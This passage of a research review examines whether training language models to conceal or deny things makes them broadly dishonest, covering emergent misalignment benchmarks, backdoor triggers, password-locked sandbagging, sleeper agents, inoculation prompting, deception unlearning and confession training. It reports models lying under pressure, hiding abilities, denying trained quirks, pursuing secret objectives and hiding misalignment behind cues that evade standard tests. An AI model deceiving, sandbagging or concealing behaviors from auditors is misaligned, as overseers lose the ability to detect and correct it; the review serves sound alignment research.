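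Much of deception's apparent lead comes from the formula, which measures an increase as a share of the room left above the baseline. The deception items pressure a model to deny a fact, and the original models already deceived on 40–70% of them, so a given increase produces a higher score. In percentage points, deception rose about as much as abusive content or discrimination. It has a narrow lead when compared with the controls, but only because the controls became more honest by roughly five points.

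The deception scores are also among the least reliable. The two models that judged the answers agreed only weakly with a human annotator on deception (0.44 and 0.36 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect). EMERGE also compares answers with a reference fact without checking what each model believes, so some answers scored as lies may be mistakes.

Domingues and colleagues also examined whether the eight behaviors rise and fall together, as they should if one persona drives them all. They calculated an effective number of dimensions,

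$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the variation along each independent direction. $D$ is 1 if all the behaviors move together and 8 if each varies equally on its own. The result was 1.63, with 77.5% of the variation along a single direction. A second direction accounted for 9.8%, and it consisted mainly of deception.

The large shared direction is weaker evidence for a common persona than it looks. The researchers subtracted each dataset's average before the calculation, so the remaining variation is mostly between models trained on the same data. Some models change more than others after the same training. For example, Ministral 3 14B deteriorated sharply on almost everything, while Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed. Those differences would produce a strong shared direction even if each behavior had a separate cause.

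The second direction agrees with a result from Wang and colleagues. When they strengthened the toxic persona in GPT-4o, the model sabotaged oversight and invented facts more often, but it did not make more false claims about tools. Strengthening a different feature, which responds to characters who lie to one another, did increase those claims. Both studies suggest that dishonesty is partly separate from general malice, so testing a model for malice isn't enough to establish whether it is honest.

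EMERGE gives mixed evidence about the general solution. If every harmful dataset led to the same internal change, models with equal overall misalignment should misbehave in the same ways. But among pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions, the largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28, about four times what sampling noise would produce. The runs may share a general component, but each dataset or model also has its own effect on behavior.

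The benchmark can't test the intent account because its controls replace bad answers with good ones, which changes both the content and the apparent intent. Testing intent requires keeping the bad answers but giving them an innocent purpose. The educational set does this for insecure code, but Domingues and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

### From false answers to kept secrets

None of the 13 datasets in EMERGE trains a model to keep a secret, and neither does the data that Hu and colleagues or Herbster and colleagues used. The EMERGE datasets contain insecure code, wrong answers, bad advice, invented facts, flattery, harmful opinions and malice. Vaugrante and colleagues trained their models to mislead about trivia, not about themselves. These experiments show that dishonesty can spread from narrow training, but they do not show that concealment causes it to spread.

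The three explanations suggest when training a model to conceal information might make it more broadly dishonest. On the persona account, the effect depends on what kind of character would give the trained answers. A Taboo model that hides its word behaves like someone playing a party game, and a model that protects a client's data behaves like a discreet professional. Neither character is known for lying about other things. The denials in AuditBench fit a dishonest character better, because the model denies a habit that it displays in other training examples. On the intent account, stating a legitimate reason for the secrecy should limit the damage. If general rules are easier to learn, a model might learn to deny everything about itself unless other examples reward it for answering honestly about its other habits.

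Researchers could test this directly with Llama 3.3 70B, which is both the base of the AuditBench models and one of the eight models in EMERGE. They could train one copy with a hidden behavior and the AuditBench denials, train a matched control without the denials, and test both on EMERGE's deception items. The original Llama model would be a poor substitute for the control, because EMERGE's controls became more honest after training on good answers. A model trained on the denials could therefore be as honest as the original and still be less honest than the matched control.

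## When concealment stays confined to its subject or trigger

Training a model on bad answers can make it dishonest about other subjects, but some false answers have hardly any effect outside their own topic. In July 2026, two researchers trained a model on false statements about a writer's gender, and this made almost no difference to its honesty on other subjects. Language models can often infer a writer's gender from a text, even though they tend to deny having such information.

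### False answers about an author's gender

The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, 400 blog posts from a public collection that records each author's gender. They asked the model to weigh the evidence in the writing and say whether the author was "male" or "female". It had to choose one, because a hedged answer can't be false. It chose wrongly for 29% of the posts. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on two pairs of datasets made from its own reasoning and answers.

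| Pair | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Answers the model got right | Answers the model got wrong |
| Overwritten | The 284 answers the model got right | The same 284 answers with the final word switched |

Each pair makes up for a weakness in the other. In the filtered pair, the wrong answers come from different posts, probably by less typical writers, so the two versions differ in more than whether their answers are true. The overwritten pair removes that difference, but its false answers contradict the reasoning just before them, so they look more like mistakes than lies.

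The main test used 90 questions about subjects that China censors, taken from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). Another model scored each answer on how far it adopted the Chinese Communist Party's framing, whether it deflected, and how fully it gave the facts. The researchers also used MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, and tests of false premises, common misconceptions, social bias, flattery and behavior as an agent.

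All four trained models adopted the party's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. The false versions scored the same as the true ones on framing and deflection, and Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern.

The true versions, which serve as the control, produced the same 14-point increase in honesty about Chinese politics as the false ones, so the effect of the falsehoods themselves was about zero. The increase must come from something both versions share, perhaps the practice of weighing evidence and committing to an answer.

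The null result is unlikely to come from an insensitive test, because the scores moved by 14 points. Casademunt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty made answers to these questions more truthful, so training on other subjects can affect these answers. However, they chose the questions because a newer model, Qwen3 32B, answered them badly, and Qwen 2.5 may have different gaps and evasions.

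A better objection is that the overwritten versions received almost the same training, since each pair of answers differs by only one word at the end of a passage of reasoning. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning and DPO on matched pairs, with similar results. The DPO result helps answer this objection if the paired answers share their reasoning, because the shared text then cancels out and the model learns only from the final word.

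Another of their comparisons is closer to concealment. When asked for help with an algebra exam, the model inferred in its private reasoning that the user was a teenager, but its answer gave study tips without mentioning this. The researchers compared training on answers that omitted such inferences with training on answers that another model had rewritten to mention them, and found no significant difference. However, leaving out a user's likely age is ordinary tact, and this training never rewarded the model for denying what it had inferred.

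### Thirty-four answers the model may have known were false

A wrong answer may be a mistaken guess rather than a lie, so the researchers also looked for false answers that contradicted information encoded in the model. They sampled 16 answers per post and kept wrong ones that a judge found persuasive, which left 34. They then used a probe to predict the gender of each post's author from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before its reasoning began. The probe was correct for 74% of the 34 answers.

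Of everything the researchers tried, only training on these knowing falsehoods made the model adopt the party's framing more often. It did not change the MASK results, and the researchers did not run all their other tests on this version of the model. If the effect is real, it suggests that training a model to assert things it represents as false has a small effect beyond the trained statements, while training it on ordinary errors does not.

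Thirty-four examples are too few to establish that. The probe was right about roughly 25 of them, which means its true accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the answers may have been honest mistakes. The probe was also trained on the authors' recorded genders, so it shows that the activations contain information about gender, but not that the model treated that information as true. A single measure could also shift by chance after training on one small set. Repeating the training with several new sets would show whether it did.

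The small number also weakens the negative result. The overwritten datasets were about eight times as large, so the MASK score may have stayed the same only because the model had so little training on statements it knew were false. The researchers suspect that broad dishonesty requires conditions missing from their experiment, such as an agent that holds private information over time and repeatedly succeeds in hiding it. AuditBench's training comes closer to these conditions because it rewards denials, but its interrogations are short and the model gains nothing by fooling anyone.

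### Backdoors and passwords

A trigger can confine a behavior even more tightly than a subject does. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the model instead agrees with the user. After training, the model follows the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase appears. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor.

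*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. With the trigger, the backdoored models produced the target behavior on 87–100% of prompts. Without it, the rate was 0–4% in all but one setting. The exception was 18%, in a setting where the target behavior was complying with harmful requests. The paper attributes that rate to the model's own willingness to comply, not to the backdoor. These figures show that the planted behavior depends on its trigger, but not whether the training changed anything else.

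Password-locked models use a trigger to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code like a 1-billion-parameter model unless it was given the password. The tasks also included math, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

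The password controlled the ability well, but Greenblatt and colleagues report a side effect. Models trained to hide their skill at some tasks also hid it on kinds of problems that the locking data had not covered. Fine-tuning on good answers in one locked subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Separate passwords worked less well, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart, such as easy and difficult math. The models seem to have learned something closer to "do badly unless there is a password" than a separate rule for each subject.

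This spread has limits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a later study at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to hide abilities. One correct demonstration of a hidden task restored full performance on it, but demonstrations of tasks on which the model was not underperforming did not help.

Triggered behavior can also survive attempts to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved maliciously only when a trigger was present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that this behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts.

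### Why a cue absorbs the training

A simplified model shows how a behavior can end up behind a cue without anyone putting it there. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer are

$$z = a + s\,b\,c$$

where $a$ is the model's general tendency to give such answers, $b$ is a tendency tied to the cue, $c$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't, and $s$ is how strongly the model represents the cue. Training changes $a$ and $b$. If the model already gives the bad answer with probability $p$, one step of training on that answer with the cue present has these effects:

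$$\Delta z_{\text{no cue}} = \eta(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_{\text{cue}} = \eta(1-p)(1+s^2)$$

This is the earlier dot-product formula applied to two weights. With $s = 3$, the tendency rises ten times as much when the cue is present as when it is absent, even though the model has never been trained on a good answer. Adding good examples without the cue lowers $a$ but doesn't change $b$, so it removes the general tendency but not the conditional one.

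In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether a cue alone is enough. Saxena fine-tuned three open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, only on harmful advice, with the same formatting instruction in every prompt. The table gives the range of misaligned answers to unrelated questions across the three models.

| Subject of the harmful advice | Instruction absent | Instruction present |
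|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0–1% | 12–23% |
| Sports | 1–3% | 9–26% |
| Finance | 6–16% | 21–40% |

Models trained on the same medical advice without the instruction gave 9.5–23.5% misaligned answers. The cue therefore left the total damage about the same but hid nearly all of it from an ordinary test. Adding good medical advice to the training data changed little. Saxena suggests that the finance models leaked more because so much general knowledge involves financial ideas. The finance and sports figures are less precise than the medical ones. Each is a multiple of 1.25% before rounding, which suggests that it was calculated from only 80 answers.

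Both the meaning and the wording of the cue mattered. One Qwen model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, and 11.2% and 10.0% of the time with two paraphrases. A behavior that becomes tied to its training context can reappear in any similar enough context, whereas a deliberately planted backdoor may need an exact phrase.

### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

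Dubiński and colleagues studied three remedies for emergent misalignment and found that each can make a model look safe on standard questions while it remains misaligned on prompts that resemble the training data. They call this pattern conditional misalignment.

One remedy is to mix in good examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 25% when the same questions were formatted to resemble a coding task. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. The format alone doesn't explain the higher rate, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the reformatted questions.

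In these results, good examples keep bad behavior from spreading in ordinary prompts, but the bad behavior that appears after a cue is broad. It includes harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training data.

Another remedy, training on good examples afterward, worked much better. After training on 10,000 helpful answers, a GPT-4o model that had previously been fine-tuned on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the reformatted questions, or about ten in 2,400, compared with zero for the original model. Wang and colleagues had removed most misalignment on standard questions with only 120 good examples, so the conditional misalignment seems to need more training to remove.

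A concealing model could have the same kind of hidden side effect. AuditBench's models learned to deny their behaviors during interrogations, so any wider dishonesty might appear only in conversations that resemble one. Researchers could check this by asking the model a few questions about its own habits before each item of an ordinary honesty test. The authorship experiment has a similar gap, because questions about Chinese politics do not resemble a request to guess a blogger's gender.

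### Requesting the unwanted behavior

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, tries to change what the training examples imply. Developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first demonstrated it with harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

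Tan and colleagues then applied the method to insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. An instruction to be malicious greatly reduced the broad misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow task. An instruction that described the flaw in the code also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the flaw did not. They could also disable a backdoor by describing it in general terms, without naming the trigger. This may depend on the ability of some models to recognize that they have a backdoor.

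They propose that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behavior. The factor $1-p$ represents this effect in the simplified model. If an instruction raises the probability of a bad answer from 2% to 90%, the factor falls from 0.98 to 0.10, and each step changes the model about a tenth as much. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that prompts work better when they draw out the bad behavior more strongly, which supports this account.

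That can't be the whole mechanism, though. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment often fail to draw out the bad behavior at all, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. In that case $p$ stays low, and any benefit may come from the other factor. The instruction would then act as a strong cue that the behavior becomes attached to.

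Dubiński and colleagues found evidence of such attachment. They trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, paired with an instruction that asked for them. When they repeated the instruction during testing, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when the wrong answers used in training came from GPT-4.1 itself instead of another model. In other experiments, harmless instructions and even ones with the opposite meaning also brought back the unwanted behavior.

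Including the reasoning behind each wrong answer lowered another model's misalignment rate under the original instruction. The rate for that model, DeepSeek-V3.1, fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that fall was not due to the reasoning, because the rate was already 6.3% when the researchers used answers from the same reasoning model with the reasoning removed. Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting in training its Claude models, and its researchers reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. They used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with reasoning included, and both features reduced the conditional effect in Dubiński and colleagues' tests.

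These results also bear on the idea that emergent misalignment depends on the intent implied by the training data. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained to write insecure code for users who wanted it for teaching. GPT-4.1 behaved normally on standard questions but gave 7.1% misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned a class. A control trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case, and GPT-4o showed hardly any effect. An innocent purpose can therefore limit where misalignment appears without always preventing it.

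The authorship researchers tried the opposite framing. One version of their prompt described the model as an expert who infers facts about writers. The other told it to play a deceiver who knows the author's gender, argues for the wrong one and never admits it. If an obvious intention to deceive makes dishonesty spread, the second version should have done more harm, but its effects had no consistent direction.

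They suggest that one deceptive prompt is too shallow to create a lasting disposition. Inoculation is another possible explanation. The deceiver prompt makes the falsehood intentional, which could make it spread, but it also requests the falsehood, which should make the model less likely to lie without being asked. These two effects could cancel out. Since the false answers had hardly spread under the original prompt, no framing could have reduced the spread by much.

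### Removing deception without losing discretion

If lying and keeping secrets depend on the same disposition, removing one should damage the other. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) provides a test of this. The paper used two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Both could answer certain questions correctly but often endorsed a user's wrong answer when the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) were to agree with the user.

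Tang and Khanna compared several ways to remove this behavior. Counterfactual distillation trains the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalizes the deceptive answers. Their own method, PACT, trains on the honest answer but adds a short passage of reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to follow it. PACT also includes ordinary examples of following a system prompt, such as using a certain format, playing a character or keeping a secret.

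They then gave each model 30 new prompts with a good reason for secrecy, such as a surprise party or a confidential business deal. The table lists the results for QwQ first, then the DeepSeek model.

| Method | Deceptive answers under pressure | Secrets kept out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 66.6%, 50.4% | 27, 28 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 0.7%, 2.5% | 2, 2 |
| NPO | 2.5%, 25.0% | 18, 25 |
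| PACT | 1.0%, 2.5% | 28, 25 |

After counterfactual distillation, the two models each failed on 28 of 30 prompts, or 56 of 60 in total. The original models had failed on five, so training added 51 failures. The method would have looked nearly perfect if only deception had been measured.

The other results suggest that the models became worse at following their instructions but kept their ability to deceive. In most of the failures, the model dropped its role and answered like an outside assistant, often listing the secret as one of several possibilities. The rate at which the models followed harmless system instructions also fell, from 94.2% to 74.8% in QwQ and from 82.4% to 54.8% in the DeepSeek model. Yet they could still bluff in games, write deceitful characters and argue for an assigned side about as well as before. The honest answers used in training were written without the pressuring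 system prompt, so the models seem to have learned to ignore system prompts in general, including those that contained a secret.

PACT shows that a model can stop lying under this kind of pressure and still keep confidences, but this doesn't happen automatically. PACT's extra examples included 20 secret-keeping scenarios, different from the test prompts, which probably account for much of the secret-keeping. Without the extra examples, PACT kept only nine and six secrets, while counterfactual distillation with them kept 26 and 24.

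The size of the loss also depends on which deceptive examples are selected. With a different selection, QwQ kept 20 secrets after counterfactual distillation and the DeepSeek model kept five. The removal is also shallow, because ten steps of training on deceptive answers brought back most of the deception, even after PACT.

Concealment training works in the other direction, teaching secrecy and possibly adding dishonesty. Tang and Khanna's results make it less likely that a model must become dishonest to keep a secret, but they don't show what happens when the training rewards false denials. Researchers could test this with the same setup by training one model to decline questions about a secret and another to deny having one, then measuring how often each endorses a user's false belief.

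## Effects on what a model knows and reports about itself

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe behavior they learned in training, even when nobody has described it to them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code could say so when asked. Direct questions also revealed that some models had a backdoor (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025, *Spilling the Beans*). A model trained to conceal such behavior tells users that it has none. If it could originally describe the behavior, the training might have taught it to withhold that knowledge, or might have damaged the knowledge itself, much as false denials can make people forget what they discussed.

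### Confession rates in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues found that KTO lowered the confession rate from about 51% to 2% in models that had learned their behavior from invented documents, and from about 9% to 1% in those that had learned it from chat transcripts. SFT lowered it less. The KTO figures are from March 2026 and apparently describe models trained on faulty data, but the corrected KTO models also confess less than the SFT models.

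The 51% is weak evidence of introspection, because the documents told those models what PRISM-4 does. The 9% is closer to what Betley and colleagues found, since the transcripts only showed the behavior without describing it. But the 9% may understate what the models knew, because the language model that wrote the transcripts had instructions to deny its quirk and to explain it away if a user noticed (Sheshadri and colleagues). Some transcripts may therefore have taught denial before the training stage that was meant to teach it.

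The system prompt also affects how often models confess. Prasanna and colleagues put 50 questions to the document-trained SFT models under three system prompts. The models confessed in about 4% of answers when given only the name PRISM-4, in 7% when asked to be open about a secret goal, and in 22% when forbidden to deny having one, compared with 0.3% for the KTO models.

None of these comparisons includes a matched control. The demonstrations in the concealment stage maintain the behavior, but nothing in that stage maintains the model's knowledge of it, so some of the confessions might have disappeared after any further training. But that can't explain why KTO models confess less than SFT models, because both kinds were trained on demonstrations of the behavior.

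### Stronger concealment or lost self-knowledge

Prasanna and colleagues consider two explanations for why the KTO models disclose almost nothing. A model that flatters everyone, for example, may know that it does so and have a stronger tendency to hide it. Or it may have lost introspective access, so that it cannot recognize the habit as its own. They favor the second explanation but are not fully confident in it.

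Their main evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve some of the information in the activation.

Prasanna and colleagues asked the models about their goals and supplied the opening words of each answer, such as "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". They took the activation at the last of these words, translated it into text, and had another model check whether the text mentioned the specific behavior, not just secrecy in general. The translations mentioned the behavior in 32–41% of cases for the SFT models, depending on the system prompt, and in 5–6% for the KTO models. Models with no concealment training scored higher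 than either.

This is weaker evidence for lost access than it looks. The opening quoted above is word for word on the list the AuditBench team used to extract confessions for concealment training, so KTO probably penalized models for naming their behavior at that point. An activation there partly reflects the words the model is about to write. A model that still has access to its secret but has learned to continue the sentence with something else could produce the same low score.

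Prasanna and colleagues point out that Activation Oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, helped an automated investigator much more with SFT models than with KTO models. But the AuditBench team developed its tools using only SFT models, which may be why they worked less well on KTO models.

Prasanna and colleagues report one result that counts against their own explanation. When they trained fresh copies of Llama on the KTO models' everyday answers, some copies began to confess and then stopped as training continued. They had seen the same pattern with the SFT models, and had suggested that those copies learned the behavior first and learned to hide it later. The same reasoning would imply that the KTO models also hide the behavior and that the copies learned this from them. Prasanna and colleagues reply that the copies may instead have picked up the KTO models' lack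 of awareness or their strange everyday behavior, but they accept that concealment could explain part of the difference.

Other results from AuditBench make it unlikely that KTO erased what the models learned from the documents. In one test, the investigator had the models continue plain text outside the usual conversation format, then had up to ten guesses at the hidden behavior. It succeeded in 82.6% of runs on document-trained KTO models and 86.6% on the equivalent SFT models. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs across the whole collection. The KTO models can evidently still write about what PRISM-4 does, but they don't apply that description to themselves when they answer as the assistant, either because they conceal it or because the link between "PRISM-4 does this" and "I do this" has weakened.

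Lost access to self-knowledge remains more plausible for the transcript-trained KTO models. No tool improved the investigator's success on them by more than 2.1 percentage points. However, they may never have known much about their own behavior. For the document-trained models, researchers could ask the same questions about PRISM-4 in the third person and then in the second. A model that answers only the third-person questions would still have the knowledge, but it would be unclear why it doesn't use it when asked about itself.

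### Training a model to admit errors

Li and colleagues instead trained models to be more forthcoming. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, uses short conversations about school-level facts, in which the model answers a question and the user then asks whether the answer was true. In half of the 770 examples the answer is false and the model admits it, and in the other half the answer is correct and the model confirms it. The model is trained on both of its replies, so it learns to give false answers as well as to admit them.

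They then gave the trained GPT-4.1 tasks with a hidden objective. In one, the model had to arrange travel for conference visitors while secretly booking only American Airlines flights, which were far more expensive. The system prompt stated the objective and told the model to keep it confidential. Li and colleagues scored the model's later admissions with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of admissions that are correct and $R$ is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it denied every objective. The trained model averaged 0.98, and it wrongly admitted to an objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

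The training may have made the model less obedient as well as more honest. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the original model followed the system instruction 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the trained model. Since the order to keep the objective secret was also a system instruction, some admissions could be disobedience rather than honesty. Li and colleagues traced the drop to the training on false answers, but leaving that part out also removed most of the transfer to hidden objectives.

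Another of their experiments suggests that honesty itself contributes to the transfer. They collected difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, and made two datasets with the same answers but opposite admissions. The model called an answer true when it was true in one dataset, and when it *believed* it was true in the other. Only the second dataset produced substantial transfer to hidden objectives. Because the first-turn answers were the same in both, any disobedience those answers caused can't easily explain the difference.

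Even so, these results concern the model's willingness to report its objective, not its self-knowledge. The objective was in the prompt, so the model could admit it without introspection. Li and colleagues warn that the results might differ for objectives learned through training.

### Confessions after the behavior has gone

In June 2026, a group that included two of the method's inventors tried it on a behavior trained into the weights. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions in the user's message that were encoded in Base64, which represents text as a string of ordinary characters. An instruction might be to reply in Polish. They also trained the model to deny afterward that it had followed any such instruction. Of the 400 test prompts, 176 contained an encoded instruction.

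After self-report fine-tuning, the model confessed in 58.5% of cases, up from 0.56%. But it followed only 8% of the hidden instructions, down from 81%, and it also confessed on 27.7% of the prompts that contained no hidden instructions.

These percentages correspond to 103 confessions and 14 followed instructions, so at least 89 of the confessions came from conversations in which the model had not done what it seemed to be admitting. Some replies just repeated the training format, such as saying that its last answer was not the truth. The model confessed about twice as often when a hidden instruction was present, but it may only have noticed a strange block of code in the prompt.

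In a control without honesty training, training on 500 ordinary examples from Alpaca reduced the rate at which the model followed hidden instructions from about 82% to 8%. This suggests that almost any further training would have removed the behavior. Building the secret into a smaller model's weights before fine-tuning didn't preserve the secret.

To check whether the model had only lost the ability to read Base64, the researchers took a Taboo model that was never supposed to say "smile" and trained it on 4,000 ordinary examples. It then said the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. This shows that the ban was fragile, but the model may also have lost the information that the word was special, since an ordinary model would say "smile" if a question called for it.

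The same thing happened in a small test of a model that had learned from documents to flatter users. It flattered the user in 22 of 25 conversations before self-report fine-tuning and in none afterward, yet its confessions rose from one to four.

A likely reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what earlier training added. A rule about coded instructions doesn't help a model fit ordinary chat data, so training on that data doesn't preserve the rule. A trained belief that contradicts what the model already knew might last longer. A different model had learned that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal, and the share of its answers that reflected this belief fell from 77% to 29% after the ordinary training. Sleeper agents also kept their triggered behavior through further training, so not every trained secret is lost this easily.

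AuditBench's demonstrations of the hidden behavior were a sensible precaution against such forgetting. Without them, honesty training can remove the hidden behavior itself, and researchers can then mistake the model's confessions for evidence that the training worked.

### Learning from the model's own errors

Self-report fine-tuning has another drawback, which comes from teaching the model to give false answers. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. They sampled ten answers to each question in a large set and kept the questions that the model answered correctly 40–80% of the time. They then trained two versions of the model on the same questions. One learned to admit wrong answers that it had never given, as in the original method, and the other learned to admit its own mistakes.

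They then tested the models on new factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly.

| Model | Wrong answers on the new questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, tested again | 9% |
| Trained on its own errors | 11% |
| Trained on supplied errors | 48% |
| Li and colleagues' original version | 43% |

Results on the simpler questions show that the habit of answering falsely spread a good deal. Li and colleagues had concluded that it did not spread far, after finding no significant loss on difficult science and math tests apart from shorter answers that left out the reasoning.

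Training on the model's own errors avoided almost all of this damage, but the honesty transferred less than it did after training on supplied errors. In one test, the model had to defend an answer supplied to it and conceal any mistake. Chaurasia and colleagues found that a model trained on supplied errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 5 points for a model trained on its own errors. The gap between the two kinds of training was also large in tasks with a hidden objective.

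Chaurasia and colleagues compared errors that the model made 13% of the time with errors it made 65% of the time, and found equally poor transfer. This seems to count against the explanation that a model believes its own mistakes, so training it to call them false doesn't teach it to be sincere. That explanation would fit the earlier finding that admissions have to match the model's beliefs. Belief could still matter if the effect depends only on whether the model has any belief in the answer, which this comparison can't test. The results come from one model and mostly from single training runs.

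For now, the version that confesses most reliably also gives the most false answers, so it makes more sense as a separate tool for questioning than as a model for the public. Li and colleagues tested a similar use by having the trained model answer questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It revealed less than it did about its own tasks, but still much more than the original did.

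### Telling denial, ignorance and invention apart

Models also invent confessions without any honesty training. When a system prompt told the original Llama 3.3 70B that it had a special goal and must not deny it, the model typically claimed that it wanted to maximize user engagement. Another model, which read 50 of Llama's answers at a time, concluded in only 8% of attempts that Llama had no hidden behavior (Prasanna and colleagues). Sheshadri and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations toward honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have. An investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% when it used this method.

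Interpreting an answer therefore requires knowing whether the behavior is present and whether the model knows about it.

| Behavior present? | Model knows about it? | Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Names the behavior | Genuine confession |
| Yes | Yes | "I have no hidden habits" | False denial |
| Yes | No | "I have no hidden habits" | Ignorant answer |
| No | Nothing to know | "I have no hidden habits" | True denial |
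| No | Nothing to know | Names a behavior | Invented confession |

The easiest way to check a confession is to test whether the behavior is present. In the June 2026 experiment, each conversation was checked for the behavior before its confession was counted. The content of a confession is also evidence. Models with a real hidden behavior tend to name the same specific habit repeatedly, while invented goals are usually vague and change from one answer to the next. Consistency isn't proof, though, because a model can also learn to repeat a stock admission.

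A control model without the behavior shows how much a confession is worth. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{confession})}{P(\text{no behavior} \mid \text{confession})} = \frac{P(\text{confession} \mid \text{behavior})}{P(\text{confession} \mid \text{no behavior})} \times \frac{P(\text{behavior})}{P(\text{no behavior})}$$

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to produce a confession as a second output, separate from its main answer (OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*). On five tests of whether it invented facts, the model invented facts and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and invented them without confessing in 2.9%. It confessed falsely in 11% and correctly reported no inventions in 42.2%, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. It therefore confessed in about 93% of the cases where it had invented facts and about 21% of those where it hadn't.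 A confession multiplies the odds that an answer contains an invented fact by about 4.5. If only one answer in a hundred contained an invented fact, a confession would raise the probability to just 4%.

A false denial is hard to distinguish from an ignorant answer because the words and the behavior can be identical. OpenAI argues that deliberate misbehavior should be the easiest kind to confess convincingly, since the model can supply evidence of what it did, but this helps only if the model confesses.

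To tell whether a model lacks knowledge or is concealing it, researchers have to look for the knowledge somewhere the concealment training didn't reach. They could ask the model about the behavior in the third person, have it predict what it would do in a given situation, or give it a task that it can complete only by using the fact it denies. If the model completes such a task and a control model fails, that would suggest the denial is false. If the model fails, the result is harder to interpret, because it may not know the fact or its concealment may extend to the new task.

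## Released models trained to withhold or deny

Companies that release language models rarely publish their training data. Outsiders can see that a model avoids a subject, but they have to infer why. Without the data, they also can't build a matched control. They can still check whether the model knows what it withholds and whether it behaves differently on other subjects.

### Censored facts in Chinese models

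Open models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them with falsehoods. To find out whether these models know the facts, Casademunt and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B and the smaller Qwen3 VL 8B Thinking. They used 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, which Qwen3 32B tends to answer badly. The authorship researchers later reused these questions. Casademunt's team collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored OpenAI model and counted how many the Qwen models mentioned or contradicted.

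The 8B model gave 26% of the facts across ten ordinary answers to each question. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it gave 73%. Those examples contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, so the model must have learned the additional facts before the fine-tuning.

Two other successful methods needed no training. In one, the researchers began the conversation with 16 unrelated questions and truthful answers, then asked the sensitive question. In the other, they dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text in which an unbiased AI was about to answer. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Having the model write the user's next message, which had exposed secrets in some model organisms, made the Qwen3 answers less honest. No method eliminated false answers.

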